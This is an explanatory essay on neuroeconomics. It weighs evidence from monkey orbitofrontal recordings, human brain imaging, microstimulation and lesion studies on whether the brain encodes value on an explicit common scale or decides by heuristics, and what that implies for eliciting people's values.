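# Does the Brain Represent Human Values as Explicit Quantities or as Heuristics, and What Follows for Eliciting Them?

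## What would it mean for the brain to represent a value explicitly?

Neuroeconomics is the study of how brains make choices that depend on what the chooser wants, such as which food to eat, which job to take, or whether to wait a month for a larger payment. Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *A framework for studying the neurobiology of value-based decision making*, described its goal as a biological account of human behaviour that both the natural and social sciences could use. Much of the field starts from an old idea in economics, that people choose by working out how much each option is worth and taking the one worth most. Economists have mostly treated this as a convenient description of behaviour, but many neuroscientists took it literally and looked for a quantity in the brain that represents each option's worth.

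Researchers still dispute whether the brain represents values explicitly. Under the clean-representation view, the brain holds explicit, separable quantities that stand for what a person values, and those quantities guide choice. Under the heuristics view, choices and judgements come mostly from context-dependent shortcuts, with no general value quantity behind them. Sripada (2026) defends a broad form of the clean-representation view in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. Hayden and Niv (2021) argue for the heuristics view in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, though they accept that a brain can work out values when it needs to and deny only that it does so by default. Sripada also allows for exceptions, and grants that strong evidence for another mechanism in a given domain would refute the clean-representation view there.

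The answer matters for value elicitation, which means finding out what a person values by asking, watching choices or recording the brain. If the brain stores a quantity for each option, then a survey, a purchase and a brain scan all measure that quantity. Each may be noisy, but their results should converge as the methods improve. If people instead form a preference while they answer (a constructed preference), there is no existing preference to measure. A different question may then produce a different answer, and neither answer need be a mistake.

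### Value, reward and policy

Subjective value is the worth of an option to a particular chooser, expressed as a single quantity. An ordinal value gives only the option's place in a ranking. If someone likes a car better than an orange and an orange better than an apple, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 and the numbers 1,000, 2 and 1 record that ranking equally well. With cardinal values, the sizes of the gaps also matter, so the gap between the car and the orange can be stated as a multiple of the gap between the orange and the apple. Changing the numbers preserves this information only if it shifts the zero point or changes the unit, *u′ = a·u + b* with *a* greater than zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Economists infer value from choices, which give information about the ordering of goods, as *Emotion and reasoning in human decision making* (2019) notes.

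A common currency is a single scale for comparing the values of unlike goods, such as food, money, safety, and the welfare of others. Sripada requires the scale to represent the magnitudes of those values, or at least of the differences between them. Hayden and Niv set a slightly stricter condition, that each option has a value of its own and not only a value relative to the other options. Both definitions allow a good to matter less the more of it one already has, and neither equates value with pleasure.

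A heuristic is a decision rule that uses only part of the available information and does not add up an option's overall value. For example, someone who always buys the cheapest tuna uses a heuristic.

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns by trial and error. Reward, in that theory, is the number that scores an outcome and drives learning. Some neuroscientists use the word for the outcome itself: Rolls (2009), in *From reward value to decision-making*, defines a reward as anything for which an animal will work. The difference matters here because a drop of juice is plainly real, while a number in the brain that scores the juice is a hypothesis. Learned value is the sum of the rewards that an agent can expect from some point onwards:

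*V* = expected total of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …)

A good meal yields reward, and the restaurant's door acquires learned value because going through it leads to the meal. Hayden and Niv direct their case at the worth of the single item, the *r* in this formula, not at *V*. A policy is a stored tendency to take certain actions in certain situations. The policy "at this corner, turn left nine times in ten" contains no record of what turning left is worth.

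This literature often discusses two brain areas. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, where researchers have recorded many neurons whose activity rises or falls with value. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, and its activity in human brain scans tracks how much people want things. Researchers study these areas with two main tools. Single-neuron recording, usually done in monkeys, uses a fine electrode to pick up the electrical pulses of individual cells. Functional brain imaging works in healthy human volunteers, but it gives a slower and coarser picture because it measures changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons.

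### Choosing as if

The economist Milton Friedman gave the standard illustration of the gap between behaviour and mechanism in 1953. An expert billiards player makes his shots as if he knew the geometry of the table and could solve for every angle. A theory that assumes he does the mathematics will predict his shots well, whether or not he does it. Friedman judged a theory by its predictions, and argued that a businessman can likewise behave as if he were maximising returns without calculating them.

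Subjective value began as a theory of this sort, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 to explain the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars if that happens on toss *n*. The chance of that is (½)ⁿ, so each possible *n* adds half a dollar to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Yet people will not pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli's answer was that the worth of money grows more slowly than the amount. If worth is the logarithm of the winnings (leaving aside the player's other wealth), the expected worth of the game is the sum of (½)ⁿ(*n* − 1) ln 2, which is ln 2, the same as the worth of receiving two dollars for certain. But a curve can fit people's choices without describing how they made them. Hayden and Niv point out that a curve that flattens fast enough to fit these choices does not fit what people choose in other settings,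 and that explanations in which people don't maximise value match the St Petersburg choices better.

Some economists, most famously Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, conclude that brain data are irrelevant to economics. *Foundations of Neuroeconomics* sets out the reasoning: economic models contain no assumptions about mechanism, so no finding about mechanism can confirm or refute them. To refute a model, a researcher has to change something in the environment and observe behaviour that the model rules out. Even testing whether sadness alters decisions currently requires people's own reports of sadness rather than a measurement of the amygdala, a region neuroscientists associate with emotion.

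Critics found this too strict. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, objected that it dismisses some facts about processing and keeps others without a principle for choosing between them. A commentary at Econlib (2006), an economics website, agreed that neuroscience cannot contradict basic economics but held that it can fill in details that theory leaves open, such as whether people value money directly. It suggested that brain scans could show whether people respond to money as they do to immediate consumption. Padoa-Schioppa (2008), in *The Syllogism of Neuro-Economics*, thought that neural data could improve economic models only by first improving psychological theories. The argument that mechanism is irrelevant is strongest when the aim is to predict behaviour in markets, and much weaker when the aim is to learn whether a survey answer reports an existing value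 or creates one, since that is a question about mechanism.

Neuroeconomists, by contrast, have generally assumed that the quantity in economists' equations physically exists in the brain. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, contrasts the traditional notion of utility as a mathematical representation of preferences with the claim that specific brain areas literally compute it. *The utility of goods or actions* describes how recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex came to look like the cardinal measure of desirability that economists had sought since Francis Edgeworth in the nineteenth century.

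Sripada draws the distinction most sharply. In the economists' axiomatic theory, the preferences come first. If they satisfy certain consistency conditions, a theorist can construct a function that summarises them; if they violate those conditions, no such function exists. In a mechanistic theory, the quantity comes first and produces the preferences. Lapses of attention and noise can affect the brain as it computes the quantity, so choices can be inconsistent even though each is based on a value. Inconsistent choices therefore refute the axiomatic theory but are compatible with the mechanistic one. Consistent choices don't prove the mechanistic theory, because a fixed rule of thumb can also produce stable preferences.

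### Three people, one apartment

Suppose three people each have to choose between an apartment by the canal and one by the station. The scores below are invented and are out of ten, with a higher score for rent meaning lower rent.

| | Weight | Canal | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.4 | 7 | 6 |
| Size | 0.3 | 4 | 6 |
| Location | 0.3 | 7 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 6.1 | 5.7 |

The adder multiplies each apartment's scores by their weights, adds the results, and takes the canal apartment because it totals 6.1 and the station apartment totals 5.7. The comparer looks at rent, then size, then location, without computing a total. She takes the canal apartment because it wins on rent and location, while the station apartment wins only on size. The repeater has rented by the canal twice before and was happy there, so he does it again without studying the figures. An observer who sees only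 which apartment each person rents cannot tell which method they used.

Further choices would separate them to some extent. If the station apartment's size score rose to 8, its total would become 6.3 and the adder would switch to it. The comparer would not switch, because the station apartment had already won on size, and the repeater would not switch either. But this test works only if the observer knows the adder's weights, which the observer ordinarily has to infer from choices too.

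A brain recording ought to look different in each case. In the adder, activity should settle before the decision at a level corresponding to 6.1 for the canal apartment, and at the same level for a smaller, cheaper apartment with the same total. O'Doherty, Rutishauser and Iigaya (2021), in *The hierarchical construction of value*, propose that the brain represents the separate features of an outcome and actively combines them by weight into an overall judgement at the time of the decision, with the lateral orbital and medial prefrontal cortex involved. An explicit value therefore need not be stored. The adder may keep only the weights and work out the total afresh each time, in which case an elicitor should try to measure the weights.

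In the comparer, brain activity should follow whichever attribute she is considering, showing the canal apartment ahead on rent and then behind on size. There should be a running tally but no signal for total value. But the tally will usually be higher for the better apartment, and Hayden and Niv warn that a system that runs on heuristics can generate internal variables that correlate with value without being value. In the repeater, seeing the canal address should trigger a tendency to accept, and a change in the rent should not affect that tendency until he has lived with the consequences. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, by O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, reviews evidence that goal-directed and habitual control of this sort rely on at least partly distinct neural systems.

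### Tests of an explicit value

Researchers who report a value signal may have shown any of several things, some far more open to other explanations than others.

The weakest evidence is a correlation, in which a neuron fires faster or a brain region responds more when an option is worth more to the chooser. O'Doherty (2014), in *The problem with value*, lists other possible causes of this pattern, including the identity of the outcome, the information it carries, bodily arousal and attention. Attention is especially hard to rule out. *The role of prefrontal catecholamines in attention and working memory* describes the typical experiment, in which the experimenter pairs a larger reward with whatever appears in the area of space to which a neuron responds, the neuron fires more, and the experimenter reports a value signal. An experimenter studying attention would use much the same arrangement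 of rewards but report an attention signal.

Decodability is a somewhat stricter criterion. A statistical model trained on recorded neural activity must predict, from new activity, how valuable the current option is. Success shows that the activity contains this information, but not what form it takes. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, a model could distinguish four sizes of juice reward, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, using activity in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). It could have done so equally well if the neurons had encoded the sizes as four unrelated labels, like the names of colours, rather than as points on a scale.

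Menu invariance is the property that a signal for an option stays the same whichever other options are on offer. The canal apartment should evoke its 6.1 beside the station apartment and beside a penthouse. A signal that drops when the penthouse appears looks more like the outcome of a comparison than like an input to one. Padoa-Schioppa (2010), presenting his recordings from OFC, listed menu invariance among the properties of the signal and drew a consequence for behaviour: if every option keeps its own number and the chooser takes the largest, preferences cannot run in a circle. He also described the signal as adapting its gain, roughly

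response = baseline + (range of the response) × (value ÷ range of values on offer)

so that one unit of value uses half of the neuron's range when values run from 0 to 2, and a tenth of it when they run from 0 to 10. Such a signal can ignore which other option is present in a given choice and still depend on the spread of values across a whole session. Anyone who wanted to read a value from it would need to know that spread.

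Additivity is a test of whether the brain uses a common currency. Hayden and Niv propose offering an animal two items together, each promising 0.05 ml of juice, in a combination it has never encountered. If the neurons carry amounts on a common scale, the pair should evoke the same response as a single familiar item that promises 0.10 ml. Diminishing returns do not affect the comparison, because the total amount of juice is the same in both cases. If the neurons instead carry labels, we would not expect this match, because a new pair has no label yet. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test.

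The most demanding requirement, which Sripada builds into his definition of the mechanistic view, is that an option's position on the scale must causally influence what the chooser does. A signal could have every property described so far and still be a by-product that no later process uses. To rule that out, an experimenter has to alter the signal and see whether the choice changes as it would if the option's worth had changed. Just any change in the choice is not enough, since stimulating the neurons that move the arm would also change which button a monkey presses. A small artificial boost to the signal for an orange should tip a close decision between an orange and an apple but not change a lopsided one.

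### Where a clean quantity might sit

All of these tests, as described, concern the moment of choice. Most defenders of a common currency have expected to find it then. That moment is also the most convenient for eliciting values, because the quantity would be active while the person considers the question.

The value might instead be in the learning signal. When the repeater first lived by the canal, something in his brain had to register that things were going well and strengthen the tendency to choose the canal again. In many models, this signal is a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. Sripada argues that even algorithms that store only a policy need a scalar of this kind during learning to set the size and direction of each adjustment, and he counts it as a common currency. Hayden and Niv partly agree. They accept that reinforcement-learning models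 presuppose rewards on one scale, but not rewards with the consistency that economists require. Whether to call this signal a value is partly a question of terminology, but the distinction matters in practice. A quantity that appears only during learning can't be measured when the person later chooses. A prediction error also measures only how far an outcome departed from expectation, so an excellent apartment that is exactly as good as expected produces none.

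The explicit quantities might instead be in a person's innate drives, from which their values develop. Reinforcement-learning models begin with a reward function specified in advance. Sripada describes it as a list of intrinsic aims, such as nourishment and safety, each weighted by importance. If evolution supplied human brains with such a list, it would be a generator of values, meaning that it produces a person's values but isn't one of them. A few exact weights might produce many tastes, loyalties and principles that are hard to separate. Someone who measured the repeater's weight on safety perfectly would still have to find out that he likes living by the canal.

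## What is the evidence that neurons encode value on a common scale?

The strongest evidence that the brain holds explicit values at the moment of choice comes from experiments in which monkeys choose between fruit juices. There is no correct choice, so a monkey that takes grape juice over apple juice shows only which it wants. Experimenters can vary the amounts from trial to trial and record from single neurons while the monkey decides.

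### The price of grape juice

*Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reported the experiment that most later work builds on. In tasks of this kind, a monkey chooses between two offers of juice, each shown on a screen as a group of coloured squares. The colour indicates the type of juice, and the number of squares indicates the amount. The monkey chooses by moving its eyes to one group.

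A monkey that prefers grape juice when the amounts are equal will still take apple juice if there is enough of it. Harvard University's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that faces one unit of grape juice and three of apple juice and takes each half the time. For that monkey, grape juice is worth three times as much as apple juice. Researchers estimate this exchange rate by offering many different amounts and fitting a curve to the choices. With invented figures, the choices might look like this:

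| Drops of apple juice offered against one drop of grape juice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on which the monkey takes the apple juice | 0% | 11% | 50% | 80% | 98% |

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, fit a curve that, apart from a term for the order in which the offers appear, has this form:

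chance of taking apple = Φ[*a*₀ + *a*₁ ln(apple drops ÷ grape drops)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability and converts zero into one half. The monkey is therefore indifferent when the bracket is zero, and the ratio of drops that makes it zero is the exchange rate, exp(−*a*₀/*a*₁). The figures above come from *a*₀ = −3.3 and *a*₁ = 3, so the rate is exp(1.1), or about 3. *a*₁ measures how consistently the monkey chooses. A monkey with the same exchange rate and a smaller *a*₁ would take the worse offer more often at two to one or four to one.

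A monkey could produce a tidy curve without using values. Padoa-Schioppa, Jandolo and Visalberghi (2006), in *Multi-stage mental process for economic choice in capuchins*, describe a leading view in which an animal learns from experience which response to make to which offers, and an observer works out the values afterwards. On that view, the monkey is more like the repeater in the apartment example than the adder. This possibility is why researchers study what the neurons do.

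Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). An offer value cell follows the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey takes it. A chosen value cell follows the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. A chosen good cell indicates only which juice that is. For the monkey above, with values in drops of apple juice, idealised cells would respond as follows:

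| Offers | Monkey takes | Offer value cell (apple) | Chosen value cell | Chosen good cell (grape) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape, 1 apple | grape | 1 | 3 | high |
| 1 grape, 3 apple | grape | 3 | 3 | high |
| 1 grape, 3 apple | apple | 3 | 3 | low |
| 1 grape, 6 apple | apple | 6 | 6 | low |
| 2 grape, 3 apple | grape | 3 | 6 | high |

The most striking evidence comes from chosen value cells. Harvard University reported that they fired at the same rate when a monkey took six units of apple juice as when it took two units of grape juice. The two drinks differed in taste and volume and matched only in value, which the researchers had worked out from the animal's choices. A neuron that tracked volume would fire noticeably more for the apple juice, perhaps three times as much.

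*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) adds two details from the same experiment. The responses did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared or which way the monkey had to look to get it, so the neurons encoded the values of juices rather than movements. The three variables also explained the activity of the whole population better than many alternatives, including the difference in value between the two offers. A difference signal is roughly what one would expect if the brain compared options without valuing them separately.

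However, a chosen value cell can't be an input to the choice, because its response depends on which juice the monkey chooses. Offer value cells could be inputs, but each responds to only one juice. If the monkey likes apple juice equally throughout a session, a cell that tracks the juice's value can't be distinguished from one that tracks the number of drops.

### Changing what a drop is worth

A monkey that has drunk a lot of one juice wants it less, even though a drop is still the same size, so satiety can help test whether neurons encode value or amount. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, had monkeys choose between bundles of two rewards, one of which lost its appeal faster than the other. As the monkeys drank, changes in their choices showed how much value each reward had lost. Responses in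 OFC followed that loss, which they would not have done if they encoded only the amount of juice.

Bundles also allow a stricter test, based on indifference curves. Each curve connects all the bundles that the chooser likes equally, on a graph with the amount of one good on each axis. If a monkey always values one drop of grape juice as much as three of apple, then two drops of grape, one of grape with three of apple, and six of apple all lie on the same straight line, since each is worth six drops of apple. If the exchange rate changes with the amounts, the line bends. The monkey prefers any bundle on a higher line, even if it contains less of one juice.

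A neuron that carries overall value should therefore respond equally to every bundle on a line and more strongly to any bundle on a higher line. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a summary of his group's research, reports both patterns in OFC. Bundles that the monkey chose equally often evoked similar responses despite containing different amounts of juice, and a preferred bundle evoked a stronger response even when the other bundle contained more of one juice. A neuron that tracked only one of the juices would fail both tests. To pass, a neuron must combine the two juices, weighting them roughly as the animal does in its choices.

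Researchers have found similar integration with other features. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review recordings from monkeys in which OFC activity depended on the delay before the juice arrived, the probability of getting it, and the effort it required. Delay and quantity had opposite effects on the neurons, as expected if a longer wait makes a drink less valuable. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC activity followed the value implied by that trade. This is better evidence for a common currency than any comparison between two drinks, because pictures and juice have almost nothing in common physically.

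The clean-representation view also predicts that the value signal can be separated from signals for other things. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from monkeys weighing benefits against costs. They found that one weighted combination of the neurons' firing rates tracked value and a separable one tracked the choice. But neurons differ in which values they encode. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports that, among 786 orbitofrontal neurons, some followed the value of a particular juice and others followed the value of whichever option had a high or a low action cost. Both kinds could encode value on a common scale, but pooling them would make it harder to recover the value of any one option.

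### The same juice on different menus

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, tested menu invariance. In each session they offered juices A, B and C in interleaved pairs, so B might appear against A on one trial and against C on the next. The monkeys generally preferred A to B, B to C, and A to C, so B was usually the worse juice in one pairing and the better juice in the other. The cells that encoded B's value still responded to it in the same way in both pairings.

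Menu invariance is hard to explain if the neurons only register how an option compares with its alternative. It also offers a mechanism for transitive preferences, where someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, though Padoa-Schioppa and Cai are cautious about how far this extends. Behavioural economists can construct choices in which people violate transitivity, and when Padoa-Schioppa and Cai were writing, no one had tested whether menu invariance fails in those cases.

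Offer value cells adjust their firing to the range of values on offer, which complicates the idea of a common scale. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that these cells use the same range of firing for a preferred juice as for a less preferred one. Suppose that a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple, and that apple offers run from 0 to 6 drops and grape offers from 0 to 4. Three drops of apple and two of grape are both half of the maximum, so each would evoke a half-strength response in its own cells. Yet the grape offer is worth twice as much as the apple offer, and the monkey will nearly always take it.

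*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) found that a monkey's preferences don't change when the experimenter changes the range of values on offer. They would change if later stages simply compared the firing rates of offer value cells, so the paper concluded that the decision circuit corrects for the way these cells rescale their responses. The common scale must therefore appear after the cells' raw responses, or in how other neurons weight those responses.

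### Money, snacks and brain scans

In a typical experiment on willingness to pay, a hungry participant bids on snacks shown in pictures. A computer then draws a random price for each snack, and the participant buys it at that price if the bid was at least as high. Bidding honestly is the best strategy because the bid determines only whether the participant buys the snack, not the price. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes the main finding of such studies, that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) reflects how much people are willing to pay for a food.

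Testing for a common scale requires the same people to value different kinds of goods, so prices for snacks alone are not enough. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Levy and Glimcher (2011) had people who had gone without food and water make risky choices for money, food and water. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps regulate hunger, mainly tracked the value of food, while the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, mainly tracked the value of money. Parts of the vmPFC and of the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions, tracked both. Only the vmPFC showed statistically significant evidence of a common scale, on which food and money of equal worth to a person would evoke similar activity.

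The same researchers then pooled data from thirteen imaging studies in a review, *The Root of All Value* (2012). They located the common representation chiefly in a subregion of the vmPFC and neighbouring OFC, and suggested that it could be used to measure preferences. Bartra, McGuire and Kable's *The valuation system* (2013) is a meta-analysis of 206 imaging studies. In the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with value, both when people faced a decision and when they received an outcome, and for money as well as for primary rewards such as food. In other regions, including the anterior insula and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, studies reported both increases and decreases with value more often than chance would produce. Arousal could explain this mixture, since very good and very bad outcomes are both arousing.

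The consistency across so many studies makes a chance finding very unlikely. But overlap on a scan doesn't show that the same neurons respond to different rewards. Separate sets of neurons for food and money could be mixed together in one region, and a scan would be too coarse to tell them apart. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also point out that imaging tends to find value signals nearer the midline of the brain than monkey recordings do, in regions with few direct connections to the area where the juice cells are. Anatomical differences between the species, the monkeys' long training, and distortion of the scanner's signal in central OFC might each explain part of this discrepancy. Until it is explained, the human scans and monkey recordings both support the theory, but they may not be measuring the same signal.

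More recent work suggests that the brain represents value both in a general form and separately for each sense. Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, scanned 20 people as they chose between sounds, between coloured patterns, or between a sound and a pattern. Each option paid out money at a rate that changed over time, so participants had to keep updating their estimates from recent rewards. The vmPFC tracked an option's value whether it was a sound or a pattern. Separate areas in the lateral and posterior OFC tracked the value of sounds and the value of patterns.

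The researchers also ran a control task with the same sounds and patterns, in which feedback told participants to repeat or switch their last choice. The separate value signals for sounds and patterns disappeared, so hearing or seeing the options was not enough to produce them. Dang and colleagues propose that the specific signals arise from two-way exchanges between the sensory areas, OFC and the vmPFC. The experiment provides less evidence about a common currency for different goods, because the reward was always money. It shows that a general signal can exist alongside more specific ones, and that someone who recorded only from OFC could mistake the value of a sound for value in general.

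### Altering the signal

*Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2013) examined how the activity of OFC cells varies when a monkey chooses differently between the same two offers on different trials. This variation doesn't show whether the cells influence the choice, so Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory later tested that by passing small electric currents through OFC while monkeys chose.

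Given the rescaling described above, a current that excites neurons for both juices should favour the juice with the wider range of offers, provided that later stages treat the extra firing as value. Suppose that apple offers are worth up to 6 and grape offers up to 12, and that the current adds a tenth of the full firing range to every offer value cell. The apple offer then gains 0.6 and the grape offer gains 1.2, so the monkey should lean towards grape. If the experimenter makes the apple range wider instead, the same current should push the monkey towards apple.

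In experiments published in 2020, the monkeys' choices shifted as this account predicts. Over 96 sessions with a current of 50 microamps, the change in the exchange rate correlated with the difference between the two ranges, at about 0.34 or slightly higher. This correlation is modest, but in 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions back to back with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts on offer. The shift usually changed with the range, so neither the electrode's position nor the particular juices can explain it. Of the results described here, this comes closest to showing that artificial activity in these cells affects a choice the way extra value would.

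Stronger currents, of 125 microamps, made choices more erratic but may have spread to nearby tissue, so Ballesta and colleagues used only 5 to 15 microamps. They showed the two offers one after the other. In 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, the exchange rate stayed about the same but choices became less consistent (a smaller *a*₁ in the formula above). In 49 sessions with stimulation during the first offer, consistency did not fall. Since the monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen the second, they concluded that OFC takes part in the comparison. This finding is less specific to value than the earlier shift in exchange rates, because disturbing any kind of comparison, including one made attribute by attribute, could make choices noisier.

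In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) made OFC neurons light-sensitive and then silenced them with light (optogenetics) while mice chose between juices. Ballesta and colleagues recount that the mice fell back on stereotyped behaviour, such as repeating their last choice or always licking on one side. These are crude heuristics, which suggests that the mice had been doing something more elaborate with OFC intact.

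Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, trained rats to choose between blackcurrant-flavoured and lemon-flavoured water. Each rat mildly preferred one flavour, and this preference lasted for months. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) made the rats less likely to take the larger reward and disrupted their flavour preferences. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, or only the connection to it from OFC, also impaired choices based on amount but left flavour preferences intact. The rats' choices could be decoded from activity in OFC earlier than from activity in the striatum. Gore and colleagues conclude that OFC relays choice information to the striatum.

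Two findings limit what this implies for a common scale. First, activity in both regions mostly reflected spatial features of the task, such as the size of the reward on the left, whereas in monkeys the OFC signal does not depend on position. Second, when the rats saw only one option, they still responded faster to cues for larger rewards with OFC silenced. Information about the cues' value therefore remained available outside OFC, at least for setting response speed.

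In people, the causal evidence comes mostly from brain injuries. EVR, a patient with damage to this part of the brain, could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus and seating plans, and drive to each one to see how busy it was, but still not decide where to eat. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai highlight a study by Camille and colleagues in which patients with OFC damage chose between combinations of foods. The patients violated transitivity significantly more often than healthy people, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai interpret this as evidence that the damage impaired the ability to compute or compare values.

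But a person whose values are noisy will also produce circles now and then. Suppose that someone ranks A above B above C and chooses the better option in any pair with probability *p*. If the three choices are independent, they form a circle with probability *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the probability of a circle rises from 9 to 16 per cent, although the ranking has not changed. In one study reviewed in *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), patients with vmPFC damage had more variable preferences that were still fundamentally transitive, which fits this account.

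Across the studies that Messimeris and colleagues review, vmPFC damage has small effects on consistency, some studies find none, and patients can still make decisions readily. They suggest that the vmPFC stabilises preferences and that other areas, including the ventral striatum, can compensate for its loss. The evidence that the vmPFC helps update values is more consistent. Patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing cues for a food after they have eaten their fill of it. The human evidence therefore supports a partial role for the vmPFC, but not the idea that every choice depends on a value encoded in one region.

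### Where an exchange rate could be stored

These experiments don't show how a monkey's brain stores the relative value of two juices, such as grape being worth three times as much as apple. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) looked for a possible answer by training 20 artificial networks of excitatory and inhibitory units. The networks learned by trial and error on several choice tasks, including some with bundles, three options or uncertain rewards. Every network developed units resembling each of the three kinds of OFC cell.

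The researchers traced the exchange rates to the strengths of the connections that carried offers into the network. These connections converted each offer into a value, and connections among the units then selected one option. When the researchers removed the connections among the units, the network could no longer choose, but it still carried information about value. The networks also handled offers that were not in their training. If a brain works this way, it stores something like the adder's weights, and an option's value exists as activity only after the option appears. A recording made while a person thinks about nothing in particular would not reveal how much they value an apartment.

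The model shows that a circuit of this kind can work, but not that monkeys have one. The researchers assigned a worth to each good, rewarded the networks accordingly, and trained one output to predict future reward. A single scale was part of the training from the beginning, so it isn't surprising that the networks learned it.

### Which tests the evidence passes

Correlation with value and decodability are no longer in serious doubt for OFC and the vmPFC, although the correlated quantity could still be something that accompanies value rather than value itself. For juices, menu invariance also holds within a session. The stimulation experiments go a good way towards meeting the causal requirement, because the size and direction of the shift in choices depended on the range of values as the theory predicts. But they come from one laboratory and tested one pair of juices at a time, and no one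 can yet stimulate only the cells for one juice in a monkey and check whether that juice's relative value changes as expected.

Additivity is less settled. Schultz's bundles show that a single neuron's response can combine two rewards, and equal responses to equally valued bundles are what a common scale requires. But a neuron could respond equally because the animal had learned what each bundle was worth. Hayden and Niv's proposed test is stricter because it uses a combination the animal has never met, so a neuron could pass it only if the brain was adding amounts.

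The single-neuron evidence also covers a narrow range of goods, mainly small drinks given to thirsty monkeys. Imaging covers many more kinds of goods but cannot show whether the same neurons respond to all of them. The monkeys also train for a long time before recording begins, and a session in Ballesta and colleagues' study contained about 400 choices between the same two juices. Hayden and Niv accept that a brain can compute values when it needs to, and a task that rewards an animal for trading one juice against another hundreds of times a day might well create that need. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai hold instead that OFC computes the value of a good whenever the good matters to behaviour, and they cite value-like responses in experiments that involved no choice. The juice experiments cannot settle this disagreement because they do not show what the same neurons would do in an animal that faced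 an unfamiliar choice only once.

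## Could those neural signals be something other than value?

Hayden and Niv accept that many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) change their firing with value, at least as experimenters measure it, but they doubt that these neurons represent value. Some of their arguments depend on details of how the experiments were run, and experiments since 2021 have made other arguments look stronger or weaker.

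### What rises along with value

A monkey that expects a large drink watches the cue more closely, becomes more aroused and moves faster to get the drink, so a neuron that tracked any of these would fire more for a better offer. Hayden and Niv add three more items to O'Doherty's list of such confounds: the vigour of the action, the surprise a valuable cue causes and the learning it prompts.

Experimenters can rule out some of these alternatives. The juice experiments, for example, separated value from the direction of movement. Punishments help separate value from arousal, since pain is arousing but has negative value. Jessup and O'Doherty, in *Distinguishing informational from value-related encoding of rewarding and punishing outcomes*, found that many of the human brain areas that process outcomes carry both a value signal and an informational one. Finding a value signal in an area therefore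 doesn't show that the area encodes only value. Covert attention is harder to control for because an animal can attend to a cue without looking at it. Each added control also makes the task less like the animal's natural behavior.

The signals could also represent the identity of the outcome. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment that measured identity and value separately and found that OFC activity followed identity. Identity can't fully explain the juice recordings, because chosen value cells responded equally to different juices of equal worth. But experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with their measure of value, and they can correct only for the influences they recorded.

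### Neurons that fall as value rises

Some OFC neurons fire more as value increases and others fire less, but Hayden and Niv note that most show no relationship with value. They suggest that the population may represent the identities of the options, with each neuron responding to each option at an arbitrary rate.

Suppose each neuron has a random firing rate for each of three juices. Those rates can fall in six possible orders, so one neuron in six will match the monkey's order of preference by chance, and another one in six will match the reverse order. A third of the neurons would appear to track value although none did. The proportion falls to one in twelve with four options and to about one in 20,000 with eight. The objection is therefore serious for experiments with a few fixed rewards, but much weaker for the juice experiments, which varied the quantities of each juice and found responses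 that followed value across many offers.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau argue in *Bridging across functional models* (2021) that a region that computes value should contain this mixture. They simulated a network in which one layer of neurons represents an item's features and another combines them. A neuron outside the network then recovers the item's value from a weighted sum of the second layer's activity. Some weights are negative, so some second-layer neurons contribute to a high value by firing less. The activity of the neurons that represent features need not vary with value at all.

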